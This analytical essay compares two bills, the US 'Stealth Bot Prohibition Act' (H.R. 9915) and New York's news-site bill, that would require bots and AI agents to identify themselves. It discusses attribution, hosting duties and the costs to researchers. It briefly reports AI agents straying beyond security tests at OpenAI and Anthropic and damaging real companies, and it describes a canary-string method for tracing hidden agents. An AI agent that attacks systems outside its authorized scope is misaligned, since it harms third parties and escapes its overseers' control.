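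The bill defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" websites and other sources on the Internet. Its examples include AI agents, but also a "client" and a "user agent", technical terms that cover ordinary browsers. The definition doesn't require the software to act without a person. Under a literal reading, someone who checks the news in Firefox is using a bot. A court would probably read the word more narrowly, but it would have to set the limit itself.

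Under the bill, a bot is a "stealth bot" if it contacts a site or other online service without first identifying itself, "including through a valid and accurate user-agent string". A bot also qualifies if it requests access without disclosing its specific nature and purpose in a format the site's operator can read. The disclosure must cover the proposed uses of page content, such as search indexing, training a model, or retrieving pages to answer a question.

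This wording clearly requires disclosure of a purpose, and "specific nature" probably means that an AI agent has to disclose that it is one. It doesn't mention the user, and it doesn't clearly require the operator's name or a contact address. A name like "python-requests/2.32" accurately identifies the software but doesn't tell a defender whom to contact.

Operating a stealth bot wouldn't be illegal in itself. The bill contains two separate prohibitions:

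- A burden clause prohibits deploying a stealth bot, directing one or causing someone to deploy one, if its visits are reasonably likely to harm or burden the technical or commercial operation of a site or other online service.
- A disguise clause prohibits intentionally concealing what a bot is so that it passes for a person, if the bot is for use with generative AI.

The burden clause doesn't require intent or actual damage, which could matter for laboratories whose agents stray onto real systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes only intentional access, whereas an operator could arguably breach the burden clause without knowing what its agent was doing. The bill also doesn't define "burden". Thousands of requests a minute would burden a small server. A publisher might also argue that an agent burdens its commercial operation by reading one article and summarising it for a user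 who never sees the advertisements.

The disguise clause requires intent but no likelihood of harm. The bill's definition of generative AI includes models that generate text or code, so it covers practically every agent built on a language model. An operator that chose a Chrome user-agent string so that its agent would pass for a person could be in breach once the agent loaded a single page. Some developers could answer that they did not intend to hide anything, because their agent runs inside a browser built on Chrome's code. That answer would be harder to believe if the developer had refused a site's request to label the agent.

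### Penalties and enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, could sue for a court order or for a civil penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation. The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. For an agent that made 200 requests to one site, the maximum penalty would be $53,000 if the whole visit counted as one violation and $10.6 million if each request did.

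State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents for damages and court orders. They would have to notify the FTC, and they couldn't sue a defendant over the same violation while a federal case was pending. Website owners would get no new right to sue, but they would keep their existing claims under other laws. The time limit for lawsuits would be six years, and the Act would take effect 180 days after enactment.

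The bill doesn't authorize the FTC to issue regulations, so the agency couldn't make binding rules on how a scanner should disclose itself or whether a signature is enough. Operators would have to wait for courts to decide case by case. The part about the states does refer to regulations under the prohibitions, but this looks like a drafting error.

The bill has no exemption for security research, testing that the owner has authorized, or journalism. Re:Create, a group whose analysis Brown cites, objects that some reporters need tools that don't reveal an investigation to its subject.

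### New York's bill for news sites

PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026) reports that members introduced the Assembly version of the bill on 8 May 2026 and that the Assembly approved the bill on 5 June. If the bill becomes law, New York will be the first state with such a rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026).

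| | H.R. 9915 | New York S9934A |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Websites, digital platforms and online services | News sites with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York |
| What a bot must disclose | Its identity, specific nature and purpose | Its software, version and company; its nature; every use the content could have |
| Harm required | A likely technical or commercial burden, but none for AI bots that pose as people | A burden on the site, or economic harm |
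| Maximum penalty | $53,000 per violation | $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Who can sue | The FTC and state attorneys general | The state's attorney general |
| New way for a site to identify the operator | None | A subpoena before any lawsuit |
| Latest confirmed status | In committee on 23 September 2026 | Awaiting the governor's decision on 13 October 2026 |

New York's bill is clearer than H.R. 9915 about who has to be named. The user-agent string must state the company behind the software, so a site would at least know where to complain:

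```
User-Agent: ExampleBot/2.1 (Example Ltd; +https://bot.example.com/purposes)
```

Under the bill, this string has to contain only the software's name, its version and the company. An operator could describe the purpose on a linked page, as in the invented example. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns that it may be technically impossible to fit all the required details into the string, but the bill doesn't require that. Writing the linked page is harder, because the operator has to list every use the content it collects "could" have, including uses it doesn't plan. Almost any article could help to train a model, and an agent that fetches a page for a user can't know what the user will do with it.

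Operators would have trouble telling which sites the bill covers. A news source can be based anywhere, but it has to work much like a traditional journalism organisation, spend substantially on original content, publish or update at least monthly, have a process for corrections, and reach 1,000 people in New York. A crawler can't count a site's New York readers, and the bill makes no exception for an operator that didn't know a site was covered. A careful operator would probably disclose its identity and purpose to every site it visits, so the bill could affect many sites other than news sources.

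Publishers would also get a way to trace bots that don't comply. A publisher could ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The subpoena would order a service provider (a company that carries or routes communications) to preserve the evidence and hand over any information it has that identifies the alleged violator. ZwillGen thinks this could affect VPN and proxy companies as well as Internet providers. It also points out that the bill doesn't appear to restrict what the publisher does with the identifying information.

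This would help most with a bot that has its own Internet connection. If an agent runs on a home computer, the provider can name only the customer who pays for the connection, so the publisher would learn who the user probably is but not necessarily who developed the agent. If an agent runs in the cloud, the provider's records might identify only the company that owns the machines, and it isn't clear that this company would also count as a service provider. EFF and other civil-society groups have written to Governor Kathy Hochul to oppose the bill, partly because of these subpoenas.

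Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the crawler bill by 13 October 2026, the latest date for which its status is confirmed. She may have acted on it since. NYPIRG counted 388 bills awaiting her decision on 4 November, and *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she then signed 40 bills and vetoed 21. If she signs the crawler bill, it will take effect 90 days later.

Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Hochul rejected mandatory warnings about inaccurate AI answers in November as "inflexible" and possibly in conflict with free-speech protections. The crawler bill might also seem inflexible to her, since it has one disclosure rule for every kind of software. The free-speech objection is weaker here, because the rejected bill would have put warnings in front of the public, even on artistic work, whereas a crawler's disclosure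 mostly goes to a server's logs.

### The publishers' case

The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* supports H.R. 9915 on behalf of news publishers. It argues that undisclosed bots overload publishers' sites and take their content, and that disclosure would let publishers block them. Publishers would also struggle to negotiate a price with the operator of a crawler they can't identify, and the resource center calls the bill a first step towards a healthy market for news content.

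Supporters of the New York bill also say that bots hurt news outlets financially. TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* reports their claim that millions of bot visits a day often overwhelm local newspapers and broadcasters, and can devalue the traffic figures these outlets use to sell advertising. News organisations that backed the bill say more than half of the traffic at some news sites is non-human, according to a story on the website of the newspaper company CNHI.

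These figures come from organisations campaigning for the bill, and they don't show what share of the bots hide their identity. A site whose traffic is half crawlers may be receiving mostly Googlebot and others that identify themselves. Other evidence supports the central complaint better. xAI's software visited Chen and colleagues' test sites under browser names from thousands of IP addresses, so a publisher couldn't have blocked it by name or by address.

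The three complaints call for different disclosures. A publisher that wants accurate advertising figures needs to know only that a visitor is automated. If its server is overloaded, knowing the operator helps, because the publisher can ask the operator to slow down. A publisher that wants to admit search engines but refuse crawlers collecting training data needs to know each crawler's purpose. Only this last complaint explains why both bills go into so much detail about the use of content.

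Neither bill would require a bot to obey a website that refuses it access. A crawler could give its name, disclose that it was collecting training data and then ignore robots.txt without violating either bill. It could also overload the server without violating H.R. 9915, because the burden clause applies only to bots that fail to disclose themselves. Publishers would still have to block the crawler themselves and rely on other laws to address any damage.

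The publishers' arguments concern software that collects web pages and don't mention port scans or penetration tests. But New York's bill defines a crawler to include software that "scans", and the House bill, H.R. 9915, defines a bot in nearly the same words. New York's bill is limited to news sites, which narrows its effect, though *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026), from the technology trade association NetChoice, still objects that the bill would cover vulnerability scanning. H.R. 9915 applies its broad definition to every online service.

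### Five visitors under H.R. 9915

The table applies the literal wording of H.R. 9915 to five hypothetical visitors. No court has interpreted the bill, so most of the answers are probabilities.

| Visitor | Disclosed identity and purpose? | Burden clause | Disguise clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler using its own name | Yes, if it lists every use of the pages | Probably no breach | No breach |
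| Internet-wide port scan, one packet per address | Unclear | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Authorized penetration test by an AI agent posing as a person in Chrome | In the contract, but not in the requests | Possible breach | Probable breach |
| Shopping agent that sends Chrome's string | No | Depends on what counts as a commercial burden | Probable breach if the developer means to hide the agent |
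| Criminal's AI agent posing as a person | No | Breach | Breach |

A search crawler could comply fairly easily by putting its name and a link to a list of its purposes in its user-agent string. The list would have to be complete, so Google, for example, would have to disclose that it also uses the pages Googlebot collects for AI-written summaries. The bill wouldn't require Google to let publishers opt out of the summaries alone.

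Suppose a university scans for open ports by sending one SYN packet to port 22 on every address. Its software seems to be a bot under the bill, because the definition includes the word "scans". A remote-login server could well count as an "online service", which the bill doesn't define. But a SYN packet has no user-agent string. If the bill requires one, no port scanner can comply, and every port scanner is a stealth bot. The word "including" allows a more sensible reading, in which the string is only one way for software to identify itself. The university could then rely on a probing.txt file at its scanning address, since the file exists before the scan and the defender can open it.

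The university probably wouldn't breach the burden clause under either reading, because a single packet doesn't burden anyone. A careful scanner that publishes nothing about itself probably wouldn't either. H.R. 9915 would therefore give defenders few new labels on ordinary scans. But an operator whose scan overloaded fragile equipment would need a court to accept the probing.txt file as disclosure.

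The user-agent requirement is a problem even for web requests. Chrome's string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for compatibility with older websites, so a court would have to decide what "accurate" means for the most widely used browser. More seriously, an agent that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth but keeps a Chrome string would still be a stealth bot on a strict reading. An unsigned agent would satisfy that part of the bill by putting its name in the user-agent string, even though a name proves much less than a signature. Congress could avoid this by accepting any recognised method of identification that suits the protocol.

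The bill fits penetration tests worst. The owner knows who the tester is and has agreed to the purpose, but the bill requires disclosure when the software requests access, and a contract signed weeks earlier may not count. In a covert test of the owner's staff, the tester will deliberately send an ordinary browser string. Testing often strains a server, which could breach the burden clause. If an AI agent runs the test and poses as a human visitor, the tester probably breaches the disguise clause even if the test damages nothing. The FTC would have little reason to sue over a service the owner had paid for, but the tester would be relying on the agency's discretion. Exempting access that the owner has authorized would remove the problem.

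Comet is a useful model for the shopping agent. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, but that conclusion might not protect a developer under H.R. 9915. The burden clause covers anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes its deployment, and the disguise clause covers anyone who conceals the bot's nature, even if that person accesses nothing. A developer that gave its agent a Chrome string to get past a shop's block could therefore be liable even if the agent ran entirely on the customer's computer.

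The customer might be liable too, since telling an agent to buy paper towels could count as directing it. NetChoice raises a similar problem with the New York bill, which doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent acts for a customer. Under the House bill, a label in the user-agent string would protect both the developer and the customer if it also disclosed the agent's purpose. The shop could then refuse the agent by name, as Amazon wants to do.

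A criminal who breaks into a server with a disguised AI agent would breach both clauses. But the intrusion is already a crime that can lead to prison, so a civil penalty adds little deterrence. The FTC would also have to find the attacker before it could collect the penalty, and H.R. 9915 lacks New York's subpoena provision.

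## What defenders gain when attackers do not comply

The strongest objection to an identification requirement is that attackers will not label their own traffic. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is an April Fools' joke based on this objection. The mock standard, RFC 3514, uses the one unused bit in the header of an IP packet to mark the packet as harmless (0) or an attack (1). Attack programs must set this "evil bit" to 1, and firewalls must drop every packet where it is set to 1. Anyone scanning for a harmless research project must leave it at 0. Bellovin adds, deadpan, that firewalls can't do their jobs if faulty components fail to set the bit.

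The joke in RFC 3514 applies to any scheme that relies on attackers to mark their own traffic. Under the RFC, receivers should treat every unmarked packet as harmless, so an attacker defeats the scheme by leaving the mark off. An identification requirement is slightly different because honest operators carry the mark and nobody has to trust the rest. Supporters can therefore reply that once honest operators mark their traffic, unmarked traffic is more likely to be hostile.

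### How much more suspicious unmarked traffic becomes

Suppose a defender receives 1,000 probes, 600 from honest operators and 400 from attackers. If nobody marks their probes, 40% are hostile. If honest operators mark 90% of theirs and attackers mark none, 60 honest and 400 hostile probes remain unmarked, and the hostile share of unmarked probes rises to 400/460, or 87%. If honest operators mark only half, it rises to 400/700, or 57%.

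In general, with G honest probes, H hostile probes, and a share c of the honest ones marked:

```
hostile share of unmarked probes = H / (H + (1 - c) × G)
```

Most of the gain comes at high levels of compliance. Raising the share of honest probes that are marked from zero to half increases the hostile share of unmarked probes by 17 percentage points, and going from half to 90% adds another 30. Voluntary compliance seems to be well below half, since little more than 30% of the survey scanners in Kasama and colleagues' study revealed their identity. If honest operators marked 30% of their probes, the hostile share would be 400/820, or 49%, not much above the original 40%. *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots* (2023) reports that harmless scanners often keep their addresses secret to get accurate results. A legal duty would raise compliance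 more than a norm only if it led operators to identify themselves despite that reason.

Attackers can also copy the mark. Suppose honest operators mark 90% of their 600 probes, and attackers put the same unverified mark on half of their 400. The marked traffic then contains 540 honest and 200 hostile probes, so 27% of it is hostile.

| | Marked: honest + hostile | Hostile share of marked | Unmarked: honest + hostile | Hostile share of unmarked |
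|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | – | 600 + 400 | 40% |
| Honest operators mark 30% | 180 + 0 | 0% | 420 + 400 | 49% |
| Honest operators mark 50% | 300 + 0 | 0% | 300 + 400 | 57% |
| Honest operators mark 90% | 540 + 0 | 0% | 60 + 400 | 87% |
| Honest operators mark 90%, attackers copy the mark onto half | 540 + 200 | 27% | 60 + 200 | 77% |

A defender who let marked probes skip inspection would now miss half of the attacks, and could be worse off than with no marks. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) attributes 35% of Internet-wide TCP scanning packets in early 2024 to the scanning tool ZMap, whose users include academics, security companies and malicious actors. A defender who treated ZMap's default packet number as a sign of research would therefore let some attackers skip inspection.

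If the defender can verify the mark, the 200 copies fail the check and go back among the unmarked probes, 87% of which are again hostile. The copies also deserve extra suspicion because their senders claimed an identity they don't hold, though an honest operator with an outdated address list will occasionally fail the check too. How much verification a mark needs depends on how defenders treat the probes that carry it. It needs a signature, or at least a matching source address, if it lets a probe skip inspection, but not if it only leads a server to refuse the request.

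Verification doesn't stop an attacker from obtaining a genuine mark under a new name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. People with something to hide have a lot to gain from a badge that is easy to get, and one study found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

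### What the calculation leaves out

The split of 600 to 400 is invented, and published measurements can't supply a real one. Koursiounis (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Scanned*, analysed two months of traffic to unused addresses, about 10 billion packets a month. Known scanners, such as research institutes and security companies, sent 51% of the packets in both months. That is not far from 600 in 1,000, but a known scanner isn't necessarily harmless, and the rest of the traffic includes undisclosed surveys as well as attacks.

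The result also depends on whether the defender counts packets or source addresses. Koursiounis's known scanners used only 0.36% of the source addresses in the first month and 0.62% in the second. If every known scanner marked every packet, the marks could account for half the packets, but a defender who investigates one address at a time would still have about 995 of every 1,000 addresses to explain.

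On a website, unmarked traffic also includes visits by people. If there are 9,000 human visits in addition to the 1,000 probes, 400 of the 10,000 unmarked visits are hostile, or 4%, before any operator marks its probes. After honest operators mark 90% of theirs, the hostile share rises only to 4.2%, or 400 of 9,460. The argument that unmarked traffic becomes more suspicious therefore works for port scans, which ordinary people rarely send, but it is almost useless for browsing unless the site has another way to tell agents from people.

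The calculation also treats all hostile probes as equally dangerous. A botnet looking for a ten-year-old flaw is no threat to a server with current software, but a single probe from an intruder who has studied the network may be a serious one.

Finally, it sorts probes by the operator's intentions. The agents that strayed from security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had honest operators, but some of the agents did real damage. If their probes had carried verified marks, they would have been among the 540. Defenders should therefore keep inspecting traffic even when its mark is genuine.

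### Fewer wasted investigations

Security teams spend much of their time on alerts that turn out to be harmless. SC Media reports that the security company Arctic Wolf analyzed more than 10,000 customer environments and found that 71% of alerts up to April 2025 were false alarms. These alerts frequently came from routine business, such as a login from an unusual place, a changed firewall rule or a new email-forwarding setting. Although the figure is good evidence of a heavy workload, it is not good evidence that identification would reduce it much, because marking outsiders' probes would remove none of the alerts that come from routine business.

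*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examines detection rules at a security operations centre. One rule treated a particular user-agent string as a sign of malicious activity and raised an alert for every web request that contained it. Some harmless software used the same string, so a single copy could trigger many alerts. The centre confirmed that such software adds significantly to unnecessary work. The study suggests exempting requests that contain a header specific to the harmless program. A standard identity header would make such exemptions easier to write, though an attacker could escape the rule by copying an unsigned header. The study also suggests allowing only one alert per client in a given period, which would save work without requiring software to identify itself.

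For scans, marks have an advantage over blocklists. Griffioen and colleagues found that scanners from known institutions keep coming back, many for more than 100 separate campaigns, while other source addresses rarely reappear. By the time a list of hostile addresses reaches other defenders, the attackers have usually stopped using them. A list of acknowledged scanners stays useful for much longer, so a defender can filter out honest traffic more reliably than hostile traffic.

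Anand and colleagues suggest that Internet providers could use such lists the other way round, to block aggressive scanners that have not acknowledged their scanning. They also found that even harmless scanning adds load to networks. On one day in October 2022, acknowledged scanners sent between 0.9% and 2.5% of all packets that passed through three routers. A mark doesn't reduce that load, but it lets the network's owner decide whether to accept it and find out whom to ask to scan less.

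### A contact, faster attribution and liability

A contact is most valuable when one agent causes trouble in many places. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical agent that begins spamming forums and overloading services without its user noticing. Each service can block the agent, but the agent can move on to another. If it shows the same ID everywhere, the company that runs it receives several complaints about that ID and can shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues concede that the company might not respond, so a requirement to publish a contact would need to include a duty to answer.

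Marks could also speed up attribution. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining records from platforms, networks and payments. It warns, however, that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents will cause incidents faster than people can trace them. Chan and colleagues (2024) similarly claim that IDs would save time in tracing scam calls but would not necessarily make an impossible investigation possible. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which took 11 days to attribute, is the best real example of the time a mark might have saved.

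Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents whose operators won't cooperate. It starts from the fact that the evidence is split. The company that sells access to a model can connect each model call to a customer's account, but can't see what the agent does elsewhere. The victim sees what the agent does, but not the account. The method connects the two:

1. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string where the agent will read it. It might be a reference code like RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
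2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the string ends up in the model company's logs.
3. The authorized body asks model companies to search their logs for the string within a narrow period.
4. The company with a match finds the account and can warn the customer, suspend the account or preserve evidence for a court.

A hostile operator could strip out odd-looking strings before they reached the model. The researchers also hide the signal in features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of a web page's subject, layout and style. Removing those features makes the agent worse at its job. In tests, plain strings identified the right session almost every time when nobody tried to evade them, and the hidden signals survived attempts to rewrite the text.

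This method could work against attackers who ignore an identification rule, if they use somebody else's model service. Unlike marks, it requires model companies to keep searchable records of what their customers' agents read, and the defender to plant the string while the agent is still active. It suits agents that read web pages or messages. A machine that answers a SYN packet has almost nowhere to put a string, and the scanning program may never pass the reply to a model.

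An identity also gives a court somebody to hold responsible. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver. Like a plate after an accident, an agent's ID wouldn't settle who caused the harm. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when necessary, as Internet providers do with customers' details in criminal investigations.

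Unverified IDs could make liability less fair. An attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, and the person wrongly accused might lack the money or expertise to show what had happened. The 2024 paper therefore advises investigators not to rely on an ID as their only evidence.

A legal duty to identify agents would add a separate ground for liability, since a regulator could penalise missing identification without proving that anyone meant to break in.

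### Who should carry the duty

A rule that "agents must identify themselves" needs a person or company behind it, because software can't pay a fine. The duty could fall on the model's developer, the company that hosts the agent, the operator or the user. (One company can have several of these roles.)

| Who carries the duty | What they can do | Evaders they could reach | Who would still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
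| Model developer | Mark the agents it runs, build marks into its agent software, trace accounts through logs | Customers who misuse its hosted models | People who run open-weight models themselves |
| Hosting company | Name the source addresses, provide a gateway that adds marks, detect scans | Customers who rent servers and leave out marks | Botnets, home connections, customers of uncooperative hosts |
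| Operator | Choose the software, describe the purpose, answer complaints | Lawful companies that would otherwise not bother | Anyone determined to hide |
| User | Choose an agent that marks its traffic and leave the marks on | Few | Most users who don't know or care about marks |

Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), an early proposal, would require any autonomous agent to produce, on demand, a cryptographic token showing that it is artificial and identifying the product. If the agent can learn, the token would also contain a fingerprint of its ownership and training history. The proposal is aimed at phone calls and chats, where a person can ask for the token. A website could also ask, and could limit the request to visitors it finds suspicious, but someone who receives a single SYN packet has no chance to ask.

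If developers had to build the token into their products, the rule would reach operators who would never have added one, though not those who removed it. The researchers also ask how to stop people from producing tokens fraudulently, for example to blame a bot for something they did themselves.

*IDs for AI Systems* assigns the main work to deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users. Each ID would refer to one session and could link to the sessions that created that session or were created by it. These links would make it easier to trace someone who split a harmful task among several agents. Chan and colleagues expect governments and services such as banks to push for IDs. A bank, for example, could demand one before an agent makes a large payment. They recommend limited trials and say that agents without IDs should keep their access.

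This would cover users who would rather not have an ID but depend on a company's hosted agent. It would not cover people who run their own agents, unless services required IDs from them too. To avoid locking these people out, the paper suggests a free automated service to issue IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. Users could also lend their IDs to others.

The 2025 paper also suggests giving agents their own "channel", such as a dedicated block of IP addresses or separate routing, which could work for scans. A SYN packet always contains a source address, so a defender could recognise agent traffic from the first packet and block it all in an emergency. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could attract agents to the channel by letting them make more requests there, which might persuade developers who disguise their agents mainly to avoid being slowed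 down. But attackers would stay on ordinary addresses, and even an honest agent might write a separate program that contacts sites outside the channel.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes requiring developers to ensure that their agents identify themselves. In return, platforms would have to disclose which agents they restrict and why. They could restrict an agent acting for an entitled user only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means. Developers that now hide their agents because sites refuse declared ones would have much less reason to do so. The proposal would therefore probably lead more shopping and research assistants to identify themselves than a disclosure duty alone would. It offers nothing to port scanners or uninvited testers, because no user has a right of access to delegate to them. Attackers who don't want permission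 would also ignore it.

All of these proposals reach evaders who depend on someone else for a model, a server or access to a service. That is a good reason to give the main duty to the operator, who knows the agent's purpose and can stop it, and a supporting duty to companies further up the chain. Model developers can mark traffic from agents they run themselves. They are less able to do so when a customer's own software calls a model, because they see only the text that goes in and out, and the probes leave from a machine they don't control.

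### Marking traffic where it leaves the host

The company that hosts the machine sending the probes can see them leave. Google Cloud already alerts customers whose agents scan ports, but it does not alert the owners of the scanned machines. A modest duty could build on these alerts by requiring the host to ask the customer for an explanation and to make sure the source address leads to a working contact.

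Most web requests are already encrypted when they leave a host's network, so to identify the sender, the host would have to offer a gateway that receives each request before encryption and adds a signature. Scans are easier to identify because the host usually controls reverse DNS for its addresses. It can give a scanning address a name that leads to a probing.txt file without changing any packets.

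Such a duty could cover a lot of scanning. In the 2021 data from Anand and colleagues, a single American cloud provider hosted 37,360 of the roughly 159,000 addresses that scanned aggressively. Only 3,799 of those belonged to acknowledged scanners, so a duty on this one company could have provided a contact for more than 33,000 others.

A duty on hosting companies would still miss most scanning sources. Griffioen and colleagues found that home connections made up 55% of sources and sent 23% of the packets. Hosting companies, excluding known institutional scanners, made up 0.9% of sources and sent 19% of the packets. Many of the home sources are probably infected devices whose owners don't know they are scanning anyone. Customers who want to avoid the duty could also move to a host in a country that doesn't impose it.

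Hosts would also have trouble telling which customers run AI agents. Google can tell on a service built for agents, but someone who rents an ordinary server can run anything on it. Chan suggests that cloud companies could investigate especially large uses of computing power, but this would miss most scanning, which needs very little. A host can observe how many addresses a customer contacts, so a duty triggered by the volume of scanning would be easier to apply than one triggered by the use of AI. It would also cover ordinary scripts, but it makes little difference to the owner of a scanned machine whether a script or an AI agent scanned it.

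### Open-weight models on private machines

None of these arrangements works well against someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, because no model company has logs of the agent's activity and no hosting company sees its traffic. Chan notes that adding identifiers is then left to the users, which does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from their tracing method.

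Attackers who use open-weight models often still leave records with other companies. Many people use these models through companies that run them, and those companies can search their logs just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Someone who runs the model on a rented server leaves records with the server's host. To avoid both, an operator needs suitable hardware of their own. To avoid the Internet provider's records as well, they need a connection that can't be traced to them.

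Some serious attackers have used hosted models instead of running their own. Chocron and colleagues point to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and to a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. They argue that attackers choose hosted models for the same reasons as everyone else, because they are convenient and the most capable. But cases like these are also the easiest to discover, since a model company had records to search. Attackers who run their own models may be more common than the known cases suggest, and a strict duty on model companies and hosts would give other attackers a reason to do the same.

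Services can still partly protect themselves by refusing agents without a verified identity. The owner of a scanned machine can't do this, because the probe arrives before the owner can refuse it. Against an attacker with a private model and an untraceable connection, that owner still has to rely on patching, firewalls and monitoring.

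## What identification costs researchers, journalists and users

An identification rule burdens honest operators even if every attacker ignores it. Most of the problems arise because a site that can recognise a visitor can also treat that visitor differently, by blocking it, showing it other prices or alerting staff. Defenders want labels for this reason, but a label can spoil work that depends on being treated like everyone else.

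### Scans that miss the networks that block them

A network that blocks a scanner drops out of the scanner's results. Administrators who block scanners probably also install updates, so blocking would bias a survey toward poorly maintained networks as well as shrink it.

Blocking scanners that identify themselves can skew a researcher's results. Suppose 1,000 servers run the same login software, of which 800 are well maintained and 200 are neglected. A known flaw affects 5% of the well-maintained servers and 40% of the neglected ones, so 120 servers, or 12%, have it. If half of the well-maintained servers block the researcher's named scanner, the researcher reaches 600 servers, finds the flaw on 100 and reports 17%. The estimate could also be too low, for example if a large Internet provider blocked the scanner for all of its customers' ageing home routers.

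In the 2020 paper *On the Origin of Scanning*, Gerry Wan and colleagues measured such gaps by scanning the Internet from seven networks and comparing which servers each could reach. A single network missed, on average, between 1.6% and 8.4% of servers for unencrypted web pages and between 8.3% and 18.2% of SSH servers. Blocking explains only part of this, because packet loss and temporary outages also hid servers. The comparison also can't count servers that blocked all seven networks. To test the effect of labels more directly, researchers could send the same scan from two neighbouring addresses and label only one.

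*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* comes closer to that test for websites. It finds that about one site in five refuses an agent that identifies itself as AI.

A researcher can reduce the bias by running a small unlabelled scan alongside the labelled one and estimating the difference, then publishing the addresses the unlabelled scan came from. A rule could allow this by accepting disclosure within, say, a week. Until then, defenders would have no one to contact about those few probes. Some owners would also object on principle, because an administrator who deliberately blocked a labelled scanner did not agree to an unlabelled one. The researcher would be putting an accurate count ahead of that refusal.

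### Tests that the client's own staff must not recognise

A company can test whether its security staff would notice an intruder by hiring testers to break in and telling only a few managers. If the testers' requests carried a label, the staff could find them by searching the logs for it, so the test wouldn't show whether they would notice an intruder whose requests had no label.

The testers can instead disclose the test to the client's managers, who then know everything a label could have told them. Before the test begins, the testers give the managers their source addresses, the dates, the systems they may attack and a phone number that someone answers at night. If an analyst raises an alarm, a manager checks it against this list and decides whether to let the test continue.

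This works only while the traffic stays on the client's systems. The real companies that Claude attacked in Anthropic's security tests had no contract to consult. A tester can guard against this with a gateway that lets unlabelled requests through to the client's listed systems and blocks everything else. If the test needs outside services, the gateway can label those requests. A law could likewise require a label unless the system's owner has agreed to go without one.

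### Investigations of prices and discrimination

Reporters who want to know how a site treats ordinary customers have to look like customers themselves. EFF gives two examples. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers that presented themselves as Firefox to investigate whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. ProPublica built a tool that simulated an ordinary Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

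Research on personalised prices faces the same problem. Brown describes a researcher who sends requests from several locations to see whether a company charges people different prices. If each request names the study, the company can change the prices it shows the researcher. Re:Create's July analysis applies this argument to dynamic pricing and algorithmic discrimination.

Investigators also fear retaliation. According to EFF, Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation and demanded that they take down published research.

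Brown also reports a broader argument from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who says that bots have long done useful work such as search indexing, security testing, accessibility audits and web archiving, and that AI has made automated access more consequential but did not introduce it. Most of these bots, however, could identify themselves without spoiling their results. An archive's crawler, for example, needs access to a site but doesn't need to pass as a person. Bankston's examples therefore support the case against indiscriminate blocking better than the case for letting bots hide their identity.

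EFF and other civil-society groups objected in an August 2026 letter to Governor Hochul that New York's bill amounts to "deanonymizing and criminalizing automated access to the open web". This is partly overstated, because the bill's penalties are civil. The bill also protects only news sites, so it wouldn't cover either of the Amazon investigations.

The letter is more convincing about subpoenas, which publishers could use to learn who runs a crawler without first showing misconduct or injury. ZwillGen sees some judicial oversight in the process but notes that a publisher could use the operator's name to send a cease-and-desist letter or bring other claims. A reporter investigating a newspaper group could lose their anonymity before any court had considered whether they had done anything wrong.

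The House bill could affect more investigations because it isn't limited to news sites. Its disguise clause would apply to a crawler like The Markup's only if it were for use with generative AI, but a reporter who gave the same job to an AI agent could breach the clause by loading one page.

Senators Wicker and Luján introduced a bill with the same name in November 2026. According to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026), 131 organisations support it. Daly and Noble (2026) oppose it on behalf of EFF in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, but accept that aggressive crawlers increasingly slow websites down or take them offline.

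Publishers answer that covert journalism is a small part of the bot traffic they see. In AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, Amelia Binder of the media company Axel Springer argues that a bot trying to hide its identity is probably not above board. She says managing bots accounts for 25% of Politico's hosting bill. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* reports that the publisher People Inc. increased the number of user agents it blocked from about 2,100 to over 30,000 when it decided to block all bots.

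Binder may well be right about most hidden bots on news sites, but that doesn't settle how a law should treat the others. An audit that opens a few thousand pages costs a large shop almost nothing. The Internet Archive (2026) joined the letter to Hochul because it sees the problem as excessive scraping, not anonymity. It adds that New York's bill would do nothing for Wikipedia, which also struggles with aggressive crawlers.

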